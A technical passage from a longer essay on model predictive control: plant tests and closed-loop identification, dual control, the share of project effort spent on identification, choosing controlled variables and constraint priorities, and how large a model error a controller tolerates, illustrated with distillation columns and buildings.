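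Engineers can also get part of a model from ordinary operating records. Process Perfecter, a nonlinear control product, took its steady-state relationships from historical data and used plant tests only for the dynamics. It still put bounds on the strength of the estimated effects, which suggests that its designers did not fully trust the historical data.

### Shorter tests, and tests under feedback

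Newer test software saves time by moving many inputs at once. Each input switches between two levels at random-looking moments, and because the switching patterns are unrelated, the fit can separate each input's effect. Zhu describes a crude oil unit with 19 inputs where a traditional test of about 14 days had produced an unsatisfactory controller. Engineers retested 13 of the inputs in two runs of about two days each, and the new controller was working well after two weeks of commissioning. Zhu puts the saving in test time at 70%. If the first test covered all 19 inputs, the saving per input was nearer 60%. Kothare and Mandler, who worked for Air Products, a company that operates plants, also report significant savings from such signals in *Novel Plant Test for MPC*.

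Engineers can also leave a controller running during the test. Despite the example above, the feedback does no harm as long as there is a test signal and the fitting method allows for disturbances. If the method doesn't allow for them, the fit can mix up the plant's response to the controller with the controller's reaction to the disturbances.

Zhu compares the two kinds of test on a deethanizer, a distillation column that separates ethane and lighter gases from heavier ones. Operators had to keep one temperature in the column within a range of 6 degrees. During a 55-hour test without feedback on that temperature, it varied over about 20 degrees, the column flooded, and the resulting model gave poor control. In a 53-hour test with feedback, the temperature stayed within 7 degrees, and the resulting controller has run without major problems. The comparison somewhat favors the second test,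 because the engineers had by then learned that their initial step changes were too large, but feedback clearly made the test easier for the operators to manage.

Feedback can also produce more useful data. Patwardhan and Gopaluni, in *A Receding Horizon Approach to Input Design for Closed Loop Identification*, simulate a distillation column in which both inputs affect both product purities in almost the same way. Moving the inputs independently mostly changes the purities together and reveals little about the small difference between them, which the controller needs in order to change one purity alone. A model from a test without feedback underestimated every steady-state effect by 14% to 20%. Raising the first purity alone takes an increase of about 40 units in both inputs on the true plant, but according to this model it takes a decrease. A model from a test with feedback got both the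 direction and the size nearly right.

Engineers also sought to reduce the need for round-the-clock supervision. *Automated closed loop step testing of process units* (Harmse, 2004), a patent assigned to the software vendor AspenTech, describes a controller that steps one input at a time while all outputs are within safe limits. If an output leaves its limits, the controller moves several inputs to bring it back. Engineers can leave such a test mostly unsupervised or monitor it remotely.

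### Can a controller run its own experiments?

Patwardhan and Gopaluni use the optimizer itself to design the test. Their controller maximizes its usual objective instead of minimizing it, so it moves the plant about as much as the limits allow. Once it has collected enough data, it goes back to minimizing. They show that for some simple models this maximizes the total information about the coefficients, although a high total can still leave an individual coefficient poorly determined.

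They also describe the new problem as convex, which is doubtful. A bowl-shaped function has one lowest point but may have several high points at the corners of the allowed region, so a search for the highest can stop at the wrong one. Even with the same model and limits, maximizing the objective instead of minimizing it removes the guarantee that made the quadratic program easy to solve. A reasonably good test may still be enough in practice.

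This controller alternates between testing and controlling. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum had asked around 1960 how a controller should do both at once. He called the problem dual control, because every input steers the plant now and also affects how much the controller learns for later.

Take a plant that follows y(k+1) = 0.9y(k) + bu(k) plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The controller's estimate of b is 0.5, and the variance of that estimate is P. The expected squared output at the next interval is

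(0.9y + 0.5u)² + Pu² + 0.25

The term Pu² is the cost of acting on an uncertain estimate. Let y be 1. If the controller were certain of b, P would be 0 and the best input would be −1.8. If P is 0.25, the best input for the next interval alone is only −0.9. After the move, standard statistics gives the new variance as

P′ = 0.25P/(0.25 + u²P)

The cautious move of −0.9 has an expected cost of 0.66 and reduces the variance to 0.14, while the bolder move of −1.8 has an expected cost of 1.06 and reduces it to 0.06. The cautious move is better if the run ends after this interval, but if the run continues for a thousand intervals, the extra information may justify the bolder one. A controller that plans only for the next interval can get stuck. If P is 2.25, it applies only −0.18, which yields almost no information, so the uncertainty remains.

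To weigh these later benefits exactly, the controller must assign a value to every combination of the output, the estimate of b and the variance, working backwards from the last interval. With 100 possible values for each of the three numbers, that makes a million combinations per interval. If a is also unknown, there are six numbers (the output, two estimates, two variances and a covariance) and 10¹² combinations. With ten unknown coefficients and one output, there are 66 numbers and 10¹³² combinations. The usual shortcut for linear plants does not work here, because the inputs affect the future variances nonlinearly. Obtaining a model optimally is therefore itself an optimization problem, which can be solved exactly only for the smallest plants.

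Most practical adaptive controllers don't plan what they will learn. They update the model from incoming data and then plan as if it were correct, as the fixed-wing autopilot of 2024 does at every time step. Some add a small test signal. By the time of Qin and Badgwell's survey, only two adaptive MPC products had reached the market: Connoisseur from Invensys and STAR from Dot Products. Qin and Badgwell attribute this, despite a strong market incentive, to "the difficulty of doing adaptive control in the real world". They don't explain the difficulty, but the examples above suggest that it arises partly because a good controller holds the plant steady, and steady data contain little information about the model. Self-tuning versions of the simpler PID controller had sold well, perhaps because a single loop has far fewer coefficients to learn.

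Vendors have since moved towards controllers that test the plant while they run it. AspenTech's *Aspen DMC3* describes a "Calibrate" mode that makes small steps in the background while the controller keeps the variables within limits. AspenTech's *Adaptive process control* reports that ExxonMobil has used this mode on many refining and chemical units. These are a vendor's claims, but they describe a commercial product, not just a research idea. The controller adds a test signal to ordinary control, under limits that keep the cost of testing acceptable, but it does not solve Feldbaum's problem.

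Some engineers avoid the plant test altogether. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Distillation Model-Predictive Control Projects* reports on four projects that replaced it with simulations based on physics and chemistry, combined with an adaptive controller. Simulation also helps with automatic testing, because the Calibrate mode needs a model to start from. Soni (2020), in *Use of Dynamic Simulation for Seeding APC Input for Quicker Benefit*, explains that engineers can obtain this seed model by stepping the inputs of a simulated plant. The controller can then refine the model on the real plant, but its first experiments depend on what the engineers knew when they built the simulation.

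## Is identification really the hard part?

The plant tests in the last section can occupy engineers day and night for two weeks, which helps explain why people call identification the hard part of predictive control. The percentages that several papers give for identification's share of the work have weak support, and they draw attention away from tasks that are neither modelling nor optimization, such as deciding which variables to control and which limits to give up first.

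### Where the percentages come from

The highest figure comes from Jørgensen and Lee, who write that identification accounts for "as much as 80-90% of the cost and time" of control system design. They count every step from the plant test to validation and cite no source for the figure. In *Progress in MPC Identification*, Zhu calls step testing and identification the most difficult and time-consuming work in an MPC project, citing "industrial experience" but giving no percentage. Zhu has seen many such projects but also sells software marketed as shortening them.

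Papers on buildings give slightly lower figures. Khatavkar, Rockett and colleagues (2025) write in *A bootstrapped automated pipeline for developing model predictive controllers for non-domestic buildings* that people typically cite modelling as taking about 75% of a project's budget. They cite *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005), a survey of research on fitting models for use in controllers, and a 1999 review by M. A. Hussain of neural networks in chemical process control. Blum, Arendt and colleagues (2019) write in *Practical Factors of Envelope Model Setup and Their Effects on the Performance* that setting up the model could take 70% to 75% of the implementation effort. They cite only a review by Rockett and Hathway, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, so the two figures may have the same origin.

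None of these papers gives hours or invoices alongside its percentage. Reviews usually repeat other people's numbers, so the figures are best treated as estimates by experienced people until somebody publishes the hours behind them. Blum and colleagues call for research to quantify the effort and cost of connecting a controller to a building's data and control systems. Without that number, nobody can calculate the cost of the whole project, so any percentage of it is a guess.

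The figures are also shares of different things. Jørgensen and Lee's figure is a share of control system design, while the building figures are shares of a budget and of implementation effort. If design were half the cost of a project, 80% to 90% of the design cost would be 40% to 45% of the total.

Zhu's account of a vacuum distillation unit at a European refinery allows a rough check of the 80% to 90% figure. The original step test ran around the clock for about 12 days, which is 288 hours of work if one engineer was always on duty. Zhu says that analysing the data can take another few weeks, and three weeks would add 120 hours. If these 408 hours were 80% to 90% of the project, engineers would have had 45 to 102 hours for everything else, including choosing the variables and simulating and commissioning the controller. Commissioning alone took two weeks on the crude oil unit in the last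 section. So 80% to 90% looks like the top of the range, unless one also counts the cost of any product that the test spoils.

Identification's share also depends on the tools. Engineers later used Zhu's software to retest six of the vacuum unit's eight inputs in 52 hours while the existing controller was running. Zhu claims that such methods can make identification three times as efficient. If identification took 75 of every 100 hours, a threefold gain would cut it to 25 hours, equal to the time for everything else, so its share would fall to half. Percentages from around 2001 may well be too high for a plant that uses automated tests today.

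Identification can account for a large share of a project's cost without being intellectually harder than optimization. A vendor writes a solver once and sells it to many plants. If the solver cost $10 million to develop and went to 1,000 plants, each plant's part would be $10,000, however difficult the mathematics was. Engineers have to build a new model for almost every plant. The cost of that repeated work is still the relevant one for judging how far a planner's competence carries over, because an existing solver can do little on a new plant without a model of it.

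### Aircraft and refineries

The linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller succeeded early in aerospace but failed to spread in process plants. This comparison does not depend on anyone's estimate. Both industries had access to the same optimizer, so something else must explain the difference.

On Gevers's account, a lack of models limited the use of optimal control until identification began to supply them. Until about 1960, engineers used control theory mainly in electrical, mechanical and aerospace work, where physics gave them reliable models. Process engineers used very simple models that described a plant as a delay followed by a gradual response. When optimal control arrived, it succeeded particularly in aerospace, "where accurate models were readily available". Gevers says researchers then developed identification because they wanted to extend model-based control to fields where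 physics could not supply a reliable model.

The comparison would isolate the effect of models only if the two industries were otherwise alike. Qin and Badgwell cite five reasons from the early MPC literature for LQG's failure in process plants: constraints, nonlinearity, model uncertainty, unusual performance criteria, and culture. Nonlinearity and uncertainty are largely problems with models. A unit's behaviour changes with its operating conditions and as its catalyst ages, so a model that was once accurate may become wrong. Constraints and performance criteria have more to do with how engineers state the problem. Some units need weights that change over time, or extra logic to distinguish operating modes, and these were hard to express in the LQG framework.

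The dates suggest that having models was not enough to get process engineers to adopt optimization. By Gevers's account, control researchers began identifying black-box models, which describe how outputs respond to inputs without using any physics, in 1965. Process engineers could in principle have combined such models with LQG control from then on. They widely adopted optimization only after engineers at Adersa and Shell wrote their own versions in the 1970s.

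Shell's first version did no more to account for constraints than LQG did, so better constraint handling cannot fully explain its start either. It used a model that engineers could get fairly directly from a plant test, and its developers worked for a company that ran the plants. This fits Qin and Badgwell's suspicion that culture mattered most.

Culture also affected the products. The LQG method includes the Kalman filter, but in 1999 only two MPC products used one. The others relied on the bias update, which reacts sluggishly to disturbances that enter at the plant's input. Qin and Badgwell think this is where neglecting LQG harmed industrial MPC most. A Kalman filter needs some assumptions about disturbances, but it does not need a more accurate model of the plant and takes little computation, so the other vendors could have adopted it.

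The aerospace comparison therefore gives moderate support to the view that models limit where an optimizer can be used. It can't show that models were the main limit, because aircraft and refineries differed in too many other ways in 1965.

### Choosing what to control

Before engineers can test a plant, they have to decide which inputs the controller may move, which outputs it should steer and which disturbances it should measure. They can't get these choices from a model, and if they choose badly, the controller can perform poorly even with a good model.

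Engineers at Shell's research centre in France had to control a hydrotreater, a unit that treats oil with hydrogen, with four reactor beds in series. They wanted to hold the average bed temperature at a target and the differences between beds near a desired profile, while keeping every bed below a maximum temperature. A disturbance in the first bed eventually reaches the other three, and the quantities to be controlled were combinations of the measurements, but a typical MPC product would have treated the four temperatures as unrelated outputs. The engineers therefore wrote a new product, SMOC, which keeps the variables in the objective separate from those it uses for feedback.

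The set of variables also changes while the controller runs, as inputs and outputs go in and out of service. Zhu's vacuum unit has 8 inputs and 25 outputs. If each of these 33 variables can be available or not, there are 2³³ possible control problems, about 8.6 billion. Most will never occur, but nobody can test them all beforehand. When there are more inputs than outputs to control, the controller can use the extra inputs to move the plant towards a more profitable point, but when there are fewer, it cannot meet all its control objectives.

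Some of these smaller problems are much harder to control than the full one. Qin and Badgwell describe a simulation of a regenerator, the vessel that burns coke off the catalyst in a catalytic cracking unit. The controller steered flue gas composition, flue gas temperature and catalyst bed temperature. When the oxygen analyser failed, only the two temperatures remained, and they respond to the inputs in nearly the same way. A supervisory routine detected this and controlled only the flue gas temperature, which engineers had given priority. With the routine switched off, the controller tried to steer both temperatures separately and made erratic, unacceptable moves.

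A better model would not have removed this difficulty. The two temperatures really do respond alike, so even with an accurate model, separating them would take very large moves, and somebody has to decide which temperature matters more.

### Ranking limits and combining aims

The same need for a decision arises when no plan can satisfy every limit. Suppose one input must be at least 6 to keep output A within its limit and at most 4 to keep output B within its own, and each unit by which the input misses its bound puts the output one unit over its limit. With soft limits and equal weights, the controller minimizes

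(6 − u)² + (u − 4)²

The lowest point is at u = 5, where both outputs exceed their limits by 1. If exceeding A is dangerous and exceeding B only costs money, this compromise is wrong. Making A's weight nine times as large moves the input to 5.8, but A still exceeds its limit by 0.2, and a small violation remains however large the weight. If A is instead ranked above B, the controller satisfies A first by setting u to 6 and accepts an excess of 2 on B.

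AspenTech's DMC-plus used such a ranking to choose the steady operating point. It solved a sequence of optimizations, starting with the highest-priority outputs, and each one had to preserve the results of those before it. Adersa's products could drop the least important of their strict limits when they could not meet them all. In both cases, the solver applied a ranking that engineers had to supply.

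Engineers also have to decide when the controller should shut off. If a tank's level will keep rising unless inflow matches outflow, and a large disturbance makes matching them impossible, DMC-plus would shut itself off with a warning. Qin and Badgwell point out that the controller could instead penalize the mismatch and keep running until conditions improve. The products also distinguished between sensors by importance. DMC-plus turned off at once when a critical sensor failed, but when a less important one failed, it replaced the measurement with the model's prediction and kept running.

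Even when no limits conflict, a controller usually has several aims. It should keep outputs on target, bring inputs towards their most profitable values and avoid sudden moves. Combining these in one objective means choosing weights, such as how much valve movement one degree of temperature error is worth. For large problems, engineers found it hard to translate their requirements into a consistent set of weights. Two Shell engineers, Prett and García, complained in 1988 that a single objective "does not allow the designer to reflect the true performance requirements". The vendors in the 1999 survey expected future products to use several objectives for this reason.

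Qin and Badgwell report that engineers spent a significant amount of time simulating the finished controller to see how it responded when outputs reached their limits and when the model was wrong. Even thorough simulation could not cover every case.

### Dividing control into layers

No single optimization runs a refinery. Engineers divide the task into layers that act at different speeds:

| Layer | Typical interval | What it decides |
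|---|---|---|
| Plant-wide optimization | A day | The best steady settings for every unit |
| Local optimization | An hour | The best steady operating point for one unit |
| Model predictive control | A minute | How to reach that point without crossing limits |
| Basic control | A second | How far to open each valve |

Adersa's engineers were already describing four similar levels in the 1970s, with production scheduling at the top. They argued that holding an output steadier is profitable mainly because it lets the layer above move the target closer to a limit.

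Suppose a product earns more the closer its temperature is to 100 degrees, but must not exceed 100. If the temperature varies with a standard deviation of 2 degrees and operators want a margin of three standard deviations, the target has to be 94. A better controller that halves the variation allows a target of 97, but the plant earns more only if a person or program raises the target. If an engineer installed a perfect model and left the target at 94, the plant would run very steadily but earn almost no extra income.

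The layers can also conflict. The steady operating point that most MPC products choose first may be unreachable if the plan has to respect limits that the first calculation left out. If that calculation is a linear program, which minimizes a linear objective under linear limits, it always has a solution at a corner where limits meet. Noise that shifts the limits slightly may change which corner is best, making the target jump back and forth. Engineers can filter the signals to steady the target, but the controller then responds more slowly to real disturbances. DOT Products avoided the separate step by computing the steady point and the moves together, which made the optimization more complex.

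### What practitioners asked for

Qin and Badgwell close their survey with questions that industrial practitioners were asking. How do you choose the variables? When is a model good enough to stop the plant test? How do you find out why a controller performs poorly? When is a nonlinear controller worth its extra expense? How do you design control for a whole plant, and how do you estimate the benefits?

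Only the question about stopping the test is clearly about identification. The question about nonlinear controllers concerns both the modeling and the computation they require. Choosing variables and designing control for a whole plant are problems of formulation, and estimating benefits is a problem of economics. None of the questions is about making the solver faster, and Qin and Badgwell say that industry's research needs were mostly in control engineering rather than algorithms.

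The list reflects the impressions of two well-placed observers rather than a poll, and one of them worked for AspenTech when the survey appeared. The survey also contains strong statements in favour of identification. Many vendors thought the plant test was the most important phase of installing DMC-plus, and Qin and Badgwell expected shorter tests to have a large effect on users' profits. They also advise companies choosing a vendor to give heavy weight to its experience with the particular process. That advice makes sense if much of the skill lies in knowing what a certain kind of unit needs, which helps with both the model and the formulation.

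### Cost, failure and reach

People who call identification the hard part may mean that it costs the most, that it causes the most failures, or that better models would do the most to bring predictive control to new plants. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

Identification is probably the most laborious part of a model predictive control project where every plant is different, as in refining and large buildings. Researchers and vendors in both fields agree on this, though nobody has published the hours spent. This is less likely to be true for cars, where one set of models serves many thousands of identical vehicles.

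There is no comparable basis for saying that identification fails most often. Jørgensen and Lee warn that a mistake in identification can jeopardize a project, but that concerns how serious such mistakes are, not how common. Failures would be hard to count by cause anyway, because practitioners were still asking how to find the cause when a controller performed badly. In Zhu's vacuum unit, for example, the original model probably underestimated the strength of several effects and omitted two others, and the controller sometimes overreacted. Yet its overall performance was acceptable, and the better model made control somewhat faster and steadier. Engineers found the fault because they had a second model to compare with the first.

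A poor model can make a controller fail. Blum and colleagues fitted many models to a simulated one-room building and used some of them to control its cooling under changing electricity prices. The cost of cooling differed by up to 20% between the best and worst models, and the worst controller cost 10% more to run than a conventional one. Low prediction error was necessary for good control but did not guarantee it. The differences came mainly from the model's structure and the starting values for the fit. Longer tests would not have helped much, since a few days of data were enough. Bad starting values can leave the fit at a poor local minimum, so part of the problem with these models was optimization.

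Gevers's history gives some support to the claim about reach, since it describes identification taking model-based control into fields where physics could not supply a model. Buildings are a current example. Blum and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet used MPC in buildings at any scale, largely because of the effort of setting up and calibrating the model. Khatavkar and colleagues add that each building is unique and that skilled engineers are already scarce. Both papers describe a shortage of models that can be built with little expert effort. Models that were more accurate but took experts longer to build would make this shortage worse.

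Khatavkar and colleagues therefore tried starting with a poor model, again on a simulated building. They turned the heating up once, recorded the response and fitted a simple equation with a delay. A controller using this crude model kept the building under control while they collected a week of better data. They then fitted a better model with genetic programming, which builds new equations from the best of many candidates. They installed this model and repeated the process eight times, without an expert designing any of the models.

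All the refitted models gave workable control over a simulated year, and they generally kept conditions more comfortable than an on-off thermostat did. But refitting didn't converge on a best model. The third refit did well on comfort and moved the heating less, but used more energy. The fifth used the least energy of all the refits but did worse on comfort. Each refit depended on that week's weather and on data that the previous controller had shaped, so there was no obvious point to stop.

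The controllers also did not reliably save energy compared with the thermostat. Khatavkar and colleagues added a term for energy use to the usual objective but set its weight to zero. They point out that such a controller can be expected to save energy only where the old controller overheated the rooms. With a perfect model, it would have held the temperature closer to its target, regardless of the effect on the heating bill. An owner who wants a lower bill has to give energy use a nonzero weight, and so decide how much discomfort to accept for each unit of heat saved.

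## How wrong can a model be before control fails?

The controller on Zhu's vacuum unit performed acceptably with a faulty model, but on a high-purity distillation column, a 4% error in one number can make a similar controller diverge. Feedback explains both results. New measurements correct most errors in the size of an effect as long as the model gets its direction right. Otherwise, each correction makes the output worse.

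### What the bias update corrects

Most industrial MPC products rely on the bias update, which adds the latest prediction error

b(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k)

to every future prediction. Qin and Badgwell explain that this amounts to assuming that a constant disturbance has shifted the output and will not change.

Take a plant that settles within one interval, so that y = Ku. The gain K is the change in output per unit of input, and the model has a gain of M instead. To bring the output to a target r, the controller chooses the next input so that Mu(k+1) + b(k) = r. Since b(k) = y(k) − Mu(k), this gives

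u(k+1) = u(k) + [r − y(k)]/M

Multiplying by K and subtracting from r shows what happens to the error e = r − y:

e(k+1) = (1 − K/M) e(k)

The error dies out if K/M lies between 0 and 2:

| K/M | Error after one, two and three intervals, from a start of 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 | Slow |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | Converges |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Exact at once |
| 1.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.13 | Overshoots, then converges |
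| 2 | −1, 1, −1 | Oscillates forever |
| 2.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.38 | Diverges |
| −0.5 | 1.5, 2.25, 3.38 | Diverges |

The output still ends up exactly on target when the plant responds 50% more or 50% less strongly than the model predicts. Overestimating the gain is safer than underestimating it, because a model with ten times the true gain makes the controller slow, while one with half the true gain makes it oscillate. A gain with the wrong sign always causes divergence because every move goes the wrong way, even when the error is as small as 0.02, as with a true gain of 0.01 and a model gain of −0.01.

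This rule assumes that the plant settles before the next measurement. If the model has the right gain but leaves out a delay of one interval, the controller makes the correct move, measures no effect and makes the move again. After a target change of one unit, the error cycles through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. With this delay, the error dies out only if K/M is between 0 and 1, which is half the earlier range.

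The bias update also fails on plants that accumulate, such as a tank whose level depends on all past inflow and outflow. Suppose an unmeasured leak lowers the level by 1 centimetre per interval. The controller corrects for the water already lost but not for further leakage, so the level stays 1 centimetre below target. AspenTech's DMC-plus therefore attributed a fraction of each prediction error to a steady drift. According to Qin and Badgwell, engineers found that fraction hard to choose, and control of noisy accumulating plants was often poor.

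### A column that a 4% error upsets

Errors in direction are easy to avoid with one input and one output, because engineers usually know whether opening a valve raises or lowers a temperature. They are harder to avoid when several inputs affect several outputs.

Skogestad (1988), in *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*, written with Morari and Doyle, considers a distillation column that separates a light component from a heavy one. The top product is 99% light component and the bottom product 1%. The controller sets the reflux L, which is liquid returned to the top of the column, and the boilup V, which is vapour sent up from the bottom. In a deliberately crude linear model, the light fractions settle after a change in these flows at

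change in top = 0.878ΔL − 0.864ΔV
change in bottom = 1.082ΔL − 1.096ΔV

Raising L by one unit and lowering V by one unit changes the top by 1.742 and the bottom by 2.178. Raising both by one unit changes the top by only 0.014 and the bottom by −0.014. The small change at the top is the difference between two much larger effects, 0.878 and 0.864.

Now suppose the model has −0.900 instead of −0.864, an error of about 4%. The difference becomes 0.878 − 0.900 = −0.022, so the model predicts that raising both flows lowers the top fraction instead of raising it. The determinant of the gains, 0.878 × (−1.096) − (−0.864) × 1.082, is −0.027 for the plant but +0.012 for the model.

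Operators might want to raise the top fraction by one unit without changing the bottom. On the true column this requires increasing both flows by about 40 units, but the controller, using the faulty model, decreases both by about 95. The top fraction falls by 2.4 units, so the error grows from 1 to 3.4. After each bias update, the controller makes a larger move in the same wrong direction, and the error grows to 11 and then to 39. The controller behaves like a single loop with K/M equal to −2.4, the ratio of the two determinants.

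Engineers call a plant ill-conditioned if some combinations of its inputs have far more effect than others. The condition number is the ratio of the largest effect to the smallest for input changes of the same overall size, and for this column it is 142. Skogestad's physical explanation is that the flow of top product has to match the amount of light component in the feed, so any imbalance between the two product flows changes both compositions a lot. Raising reflux and boilup together does not change the product flows. It only circulates more material inside the column, which makes both products slightly purer.

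Skogestad and Morari (1987), in *Implications of Large RGA Elements on Control Performance*, show how to find which gains are sensitive. The relative gain is an input's effect on an output with the other input fixed, divided by its effect with the other output held constant. With boilup fixed, a unit of reflux raises the top fraction by 0.878. If boilup moves to keep the bottom fraction constant, the same unit raises it by only 0.025, so the relative gain is 0.878/0.025, or about 35. A fractional error in a gain of 1 divided by its relative gain is enough to make the determinant zero, and any larger error in the same direction flips the determinant's sign. For the gain of −0.864, which has a relative gain of about −34, this error is 2.9%. If all four gains can be wrong at once, errors of 0.7% in each are enough.

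Skogestad and Morari warn against applying these limits to changes in the column itself. A real column's gains vary widely with operating conditions, but they vary together, so the determinant of its gain matrix never reaches zero. A fitted model's determinant can reach zero, because noise in separate plant tests can push each gain in a different direction. Jørgensen and Lee therefore note that testing one input at a time may not produce adequate models of ill-conditioned plants.

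Even with exact gains, control can be poor because valves do not deliver exactly the flows that the controller requests. If the controller requests a rise in flow from 100 to 110 and the flow rises to 111, the change is off by 10% even though the flow is off by less than 1%. Skogestad and Morari doubted that real plants could get the error in the change below about 5%. Skogestad simulated a controller that had the exact gains, with reflux changing by 20% more than requested and boilup by 20% less. After a request for one more unit at the top, both compositions rose by about 6 units before settling at the right values. No operator would accept this response, even though the loop was stable.

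### Avoiding the difficult direction

A controller can tolerate these errors if it does not try to move the plant quickly in its least responsive direction. In Skogestad's simulations, valve errors had little effect on two simple loops that each controlled one composition, but the loops responded very slowly to some changes. *LV-Control of a high-purity distillation column* (Skogestad and Morari, 1988) reports similar results with a more realistic model. Simple loops were insensitive to model error, but input errors made a controller designed to cancel the interactions unacceptable.

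Choosing different inputs made the controller more tolerant of errors, without more accurate gains. When Skogestad used the flow of top product instead of reflux, the controller kept its fast response despite 20% errors in both inputs. The plant was still ill-conditioned, with a condition number of 71, but an error in boilup no longer changed the product flows, which have the strongest effect on the compositions.

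Honeywell's controller used one of two methods that Qin and Badgwell describe in commercial products. It split the model into independent directions and discarded those in which the plant hardly moves. When two outputs responded almost identically, it in effect controlled their weighted average. This gives up some control, but little is lost if the discarded effect is smaller than the uncertainty in the model.

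DMC-plus instead penalized changes in the inputs. The penalty makes the controller less aggressive, but it cannot correct a wrong sign. With the faulty column model, a penalty of 0.01 on each squared move, against 1 on each squared error, reduces the growth of the error from 238% per interval to about 0.8%. If the controller runs once a minute, the error still doubles about every hour and a half. No penalty, however large, stops the growth. Operators may find this slow drift harder to trace to the model than an immediate failure.

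Practitioners also often adjust individual gains by hand. Each adjustment changes how that gain interacts with all the others, so fixing one pair of outputs may create a problem elsewhere.

### Good for one purpose, bad for another

The faulty column model is still good enough for some purposes. Suppose operators want both light fractions to rise in the ratio 0.625 to 0.781, the direction in which the column moves most easily. The controller's first move removes 97% of the error. The remaining 3% will grow if the controller keeps trying to correct the two outputs separately, but a controller that steers only their combined level can use this model safely.

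Gevers gives a simple example of how a model's quality depends on its use. The plant is 1/(s+1) in engineers' notation, or dy/dt = −y + u, and the model is 1/s, or dy/dt = u. If the input is held at 1 for ten units of time, the plant's output settles at 1 while the model predicts 10, so the model is very poor as a general description of the plant.

Now let a controller apply u = c(r − y), where r is the target and c is the strength of the feedback. For a target of 1:

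| c | Plant settles at | Model settles at | Plant's time constant | Model's time constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

With strong feedback, the missing −y term hardly matters, because the controller's response to y is a hundred times larger. Ljung's example from the section on plant tests is the reverse case, in which a model passed validation but was unfit for designing a fast controller.

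Engineers could use an exact model for any purpose. Since every real model is approximate, Gevers argues that they should design the identification so that the remaining errors do the least damage to the intended controller. But they cannot design that controller until they have the model. When they plan the plant test, they usually know only what performance they want and perhaps something about the plant.

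How accurate the model must be therefore depends on the objective. An engineer can change a target or a weight within minutes. If the new objective requires faster control, or separate control of two outputs that the old controller moved together, the model may no longer be good enough, even though the plant hasn't changed.

### How lost performance grows with the error

A model error that leaves the loop stable can still make control worse. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, calculate how much worse for a linear plant with a quadratic cost and no constraints. Their controller uses certainty equivalence, which means that it treats the fitted model as exact. If the errors in the model's matrices A and B are at most ε, and ε is small enough, then

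Ĵ − J* ≤ Cε²

Here Ĵ is the average cost with the fitted model, J* is the cost with a perfect model, and C depends on the plant.

A plant with one state shows where the square comes from. Let x(k+1) = ax(k) + u(k) + w(k), where w is random noise with a variance of 1. The cost is the average of x², with no penalty on the input. A controller with an estimate â applies u = −âx, which leaves

x(k+1) = εx(k) + w(k),  with ε = a − â

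The average of x² is then 1/(1 − ε²), compared with 1 for a perfect model:

| Model error ε | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 426% |
| 1 or more | No limit; the loop is not stable |

When the model error is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the extra control cost, because the cost is lowest when the model is exact and a smooth curve is almost flat near its minimum. For larger errors, the extra cost grows much faster than the square of the error.

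Halving the model error takes about four times as many samples, so Mania and colleagues conclude that the performance loss is inversely proportional to the number of samples. If 100 samples leave a loss of 4%, then 400 leave about 1% and 1,600 leave about 0.25%, so a longer plant test brings little benefit once the model is reasonably good.

However, the proof covers only very small errors. If the largest of the numbers that describe the plant, its best controller and its cost is 1, the general theorem requires ε to be about 0.003 at most. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) gives a similar bound for errors no larger than 1/(256P⁵), where P is the size of a matrix that measures the cost of control with a perfect model. This limit is 0.004 if P is 1 and 0.0001 if P is 2. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary (the loop in the example is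 stable for any error below 1), so they give engineers little help in deciding how accurate a particular model has to be.

Constraints also limit what the result implies for industrial MPC. If a unit is most profitable at a constraint, the profit curve is not flat there, and lost income need not follow the square rule.

Mania and colleagues compare their controller, which treats the model as exact, with an earlier one by Dean and colleagues that allows for model error in its design. The guaranteed loss of that robust controller grows in proportion to ε instead of ε², so its guarantee is worse when the model is very accurate, but it holds for much larger errors. The robust controller is therefore the better choice when the model is only moderately accurate, but not once the model is good.

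### Designing for a wrong model

The simplest precaution is detuning, which means making the controller less aggressive. With a penalty λ on squared input changes, the single-loop rule becomes

e(k+1) = [1 − KM/(M² + λ)] e(k)

Suppose the plant's gain is 2.5 times the model's. Without a penalty, the error is multiplied by −1.5 in each interval and diverges. With a penalty of λ = M², it is multiplied by −0.25 and quickly dies out. If the model is correct, the same penalty makes the error halve in each interval instead of disappearing at once.

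Some products do the same with a reference trajectory, a gradual path from the present output to the target. A slower path lets the controller tolerate a larger model error. All the products in Qin and Badgwell's survey could be detuned in some way, but the trade-off between performance and safety was generally unclear to the engineers choosing the settings.

In robust MPC, engineers specify how wrong the model might be, and the design accounts for every plant in that range. Suppose K is between 1 and 3. A controller that assumes M = 1 diverges if K is 3. With M = 2, the error is multiplied by a number between −0.5 and 0.5, so it at least halves in each interval whatever K is. No other value of M gives as good a guarantee. If K could be anywhere between −1 and 3, no value of M works, because any move that reduces the error when K is positive increases it when K is negative.

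Skogestad and Morari state an equivalent result for plants with several inputs. If the determinant of the plant's gain matrix may be zero, no controller is guaranteed to remove lasting errors from all the outputs. Robust design can therefore make up for uncertainty about the size of an effect, but not about its direction. Engineers have to determine the direction from physical knowledge or a better plant test, such as one run under feedback.

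In 1999 only Honeywell's product used estimates of model uncertainty in its design, choosing settings for the worst case in the range. Users of the other products had to rely on simulation. Qin and Badgwell add that most academic results on robust MPC could not handle even a change of target. They also conclude that engineers cannot tell when a model is accurate enough for a given controller until they can connect model uncertainty to performance.

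Robust methods also need a realistic estimate of the uncertainty. Jørgensen and Lee write that "good theories with wrong assumptions are just as ineffective as bad theories." They report that engineers seldom had a realistic estimate because information about the noise was missing or very inaccurate, and nonlinearity and valve errors added to the uncertainty.

### Outside the tested range

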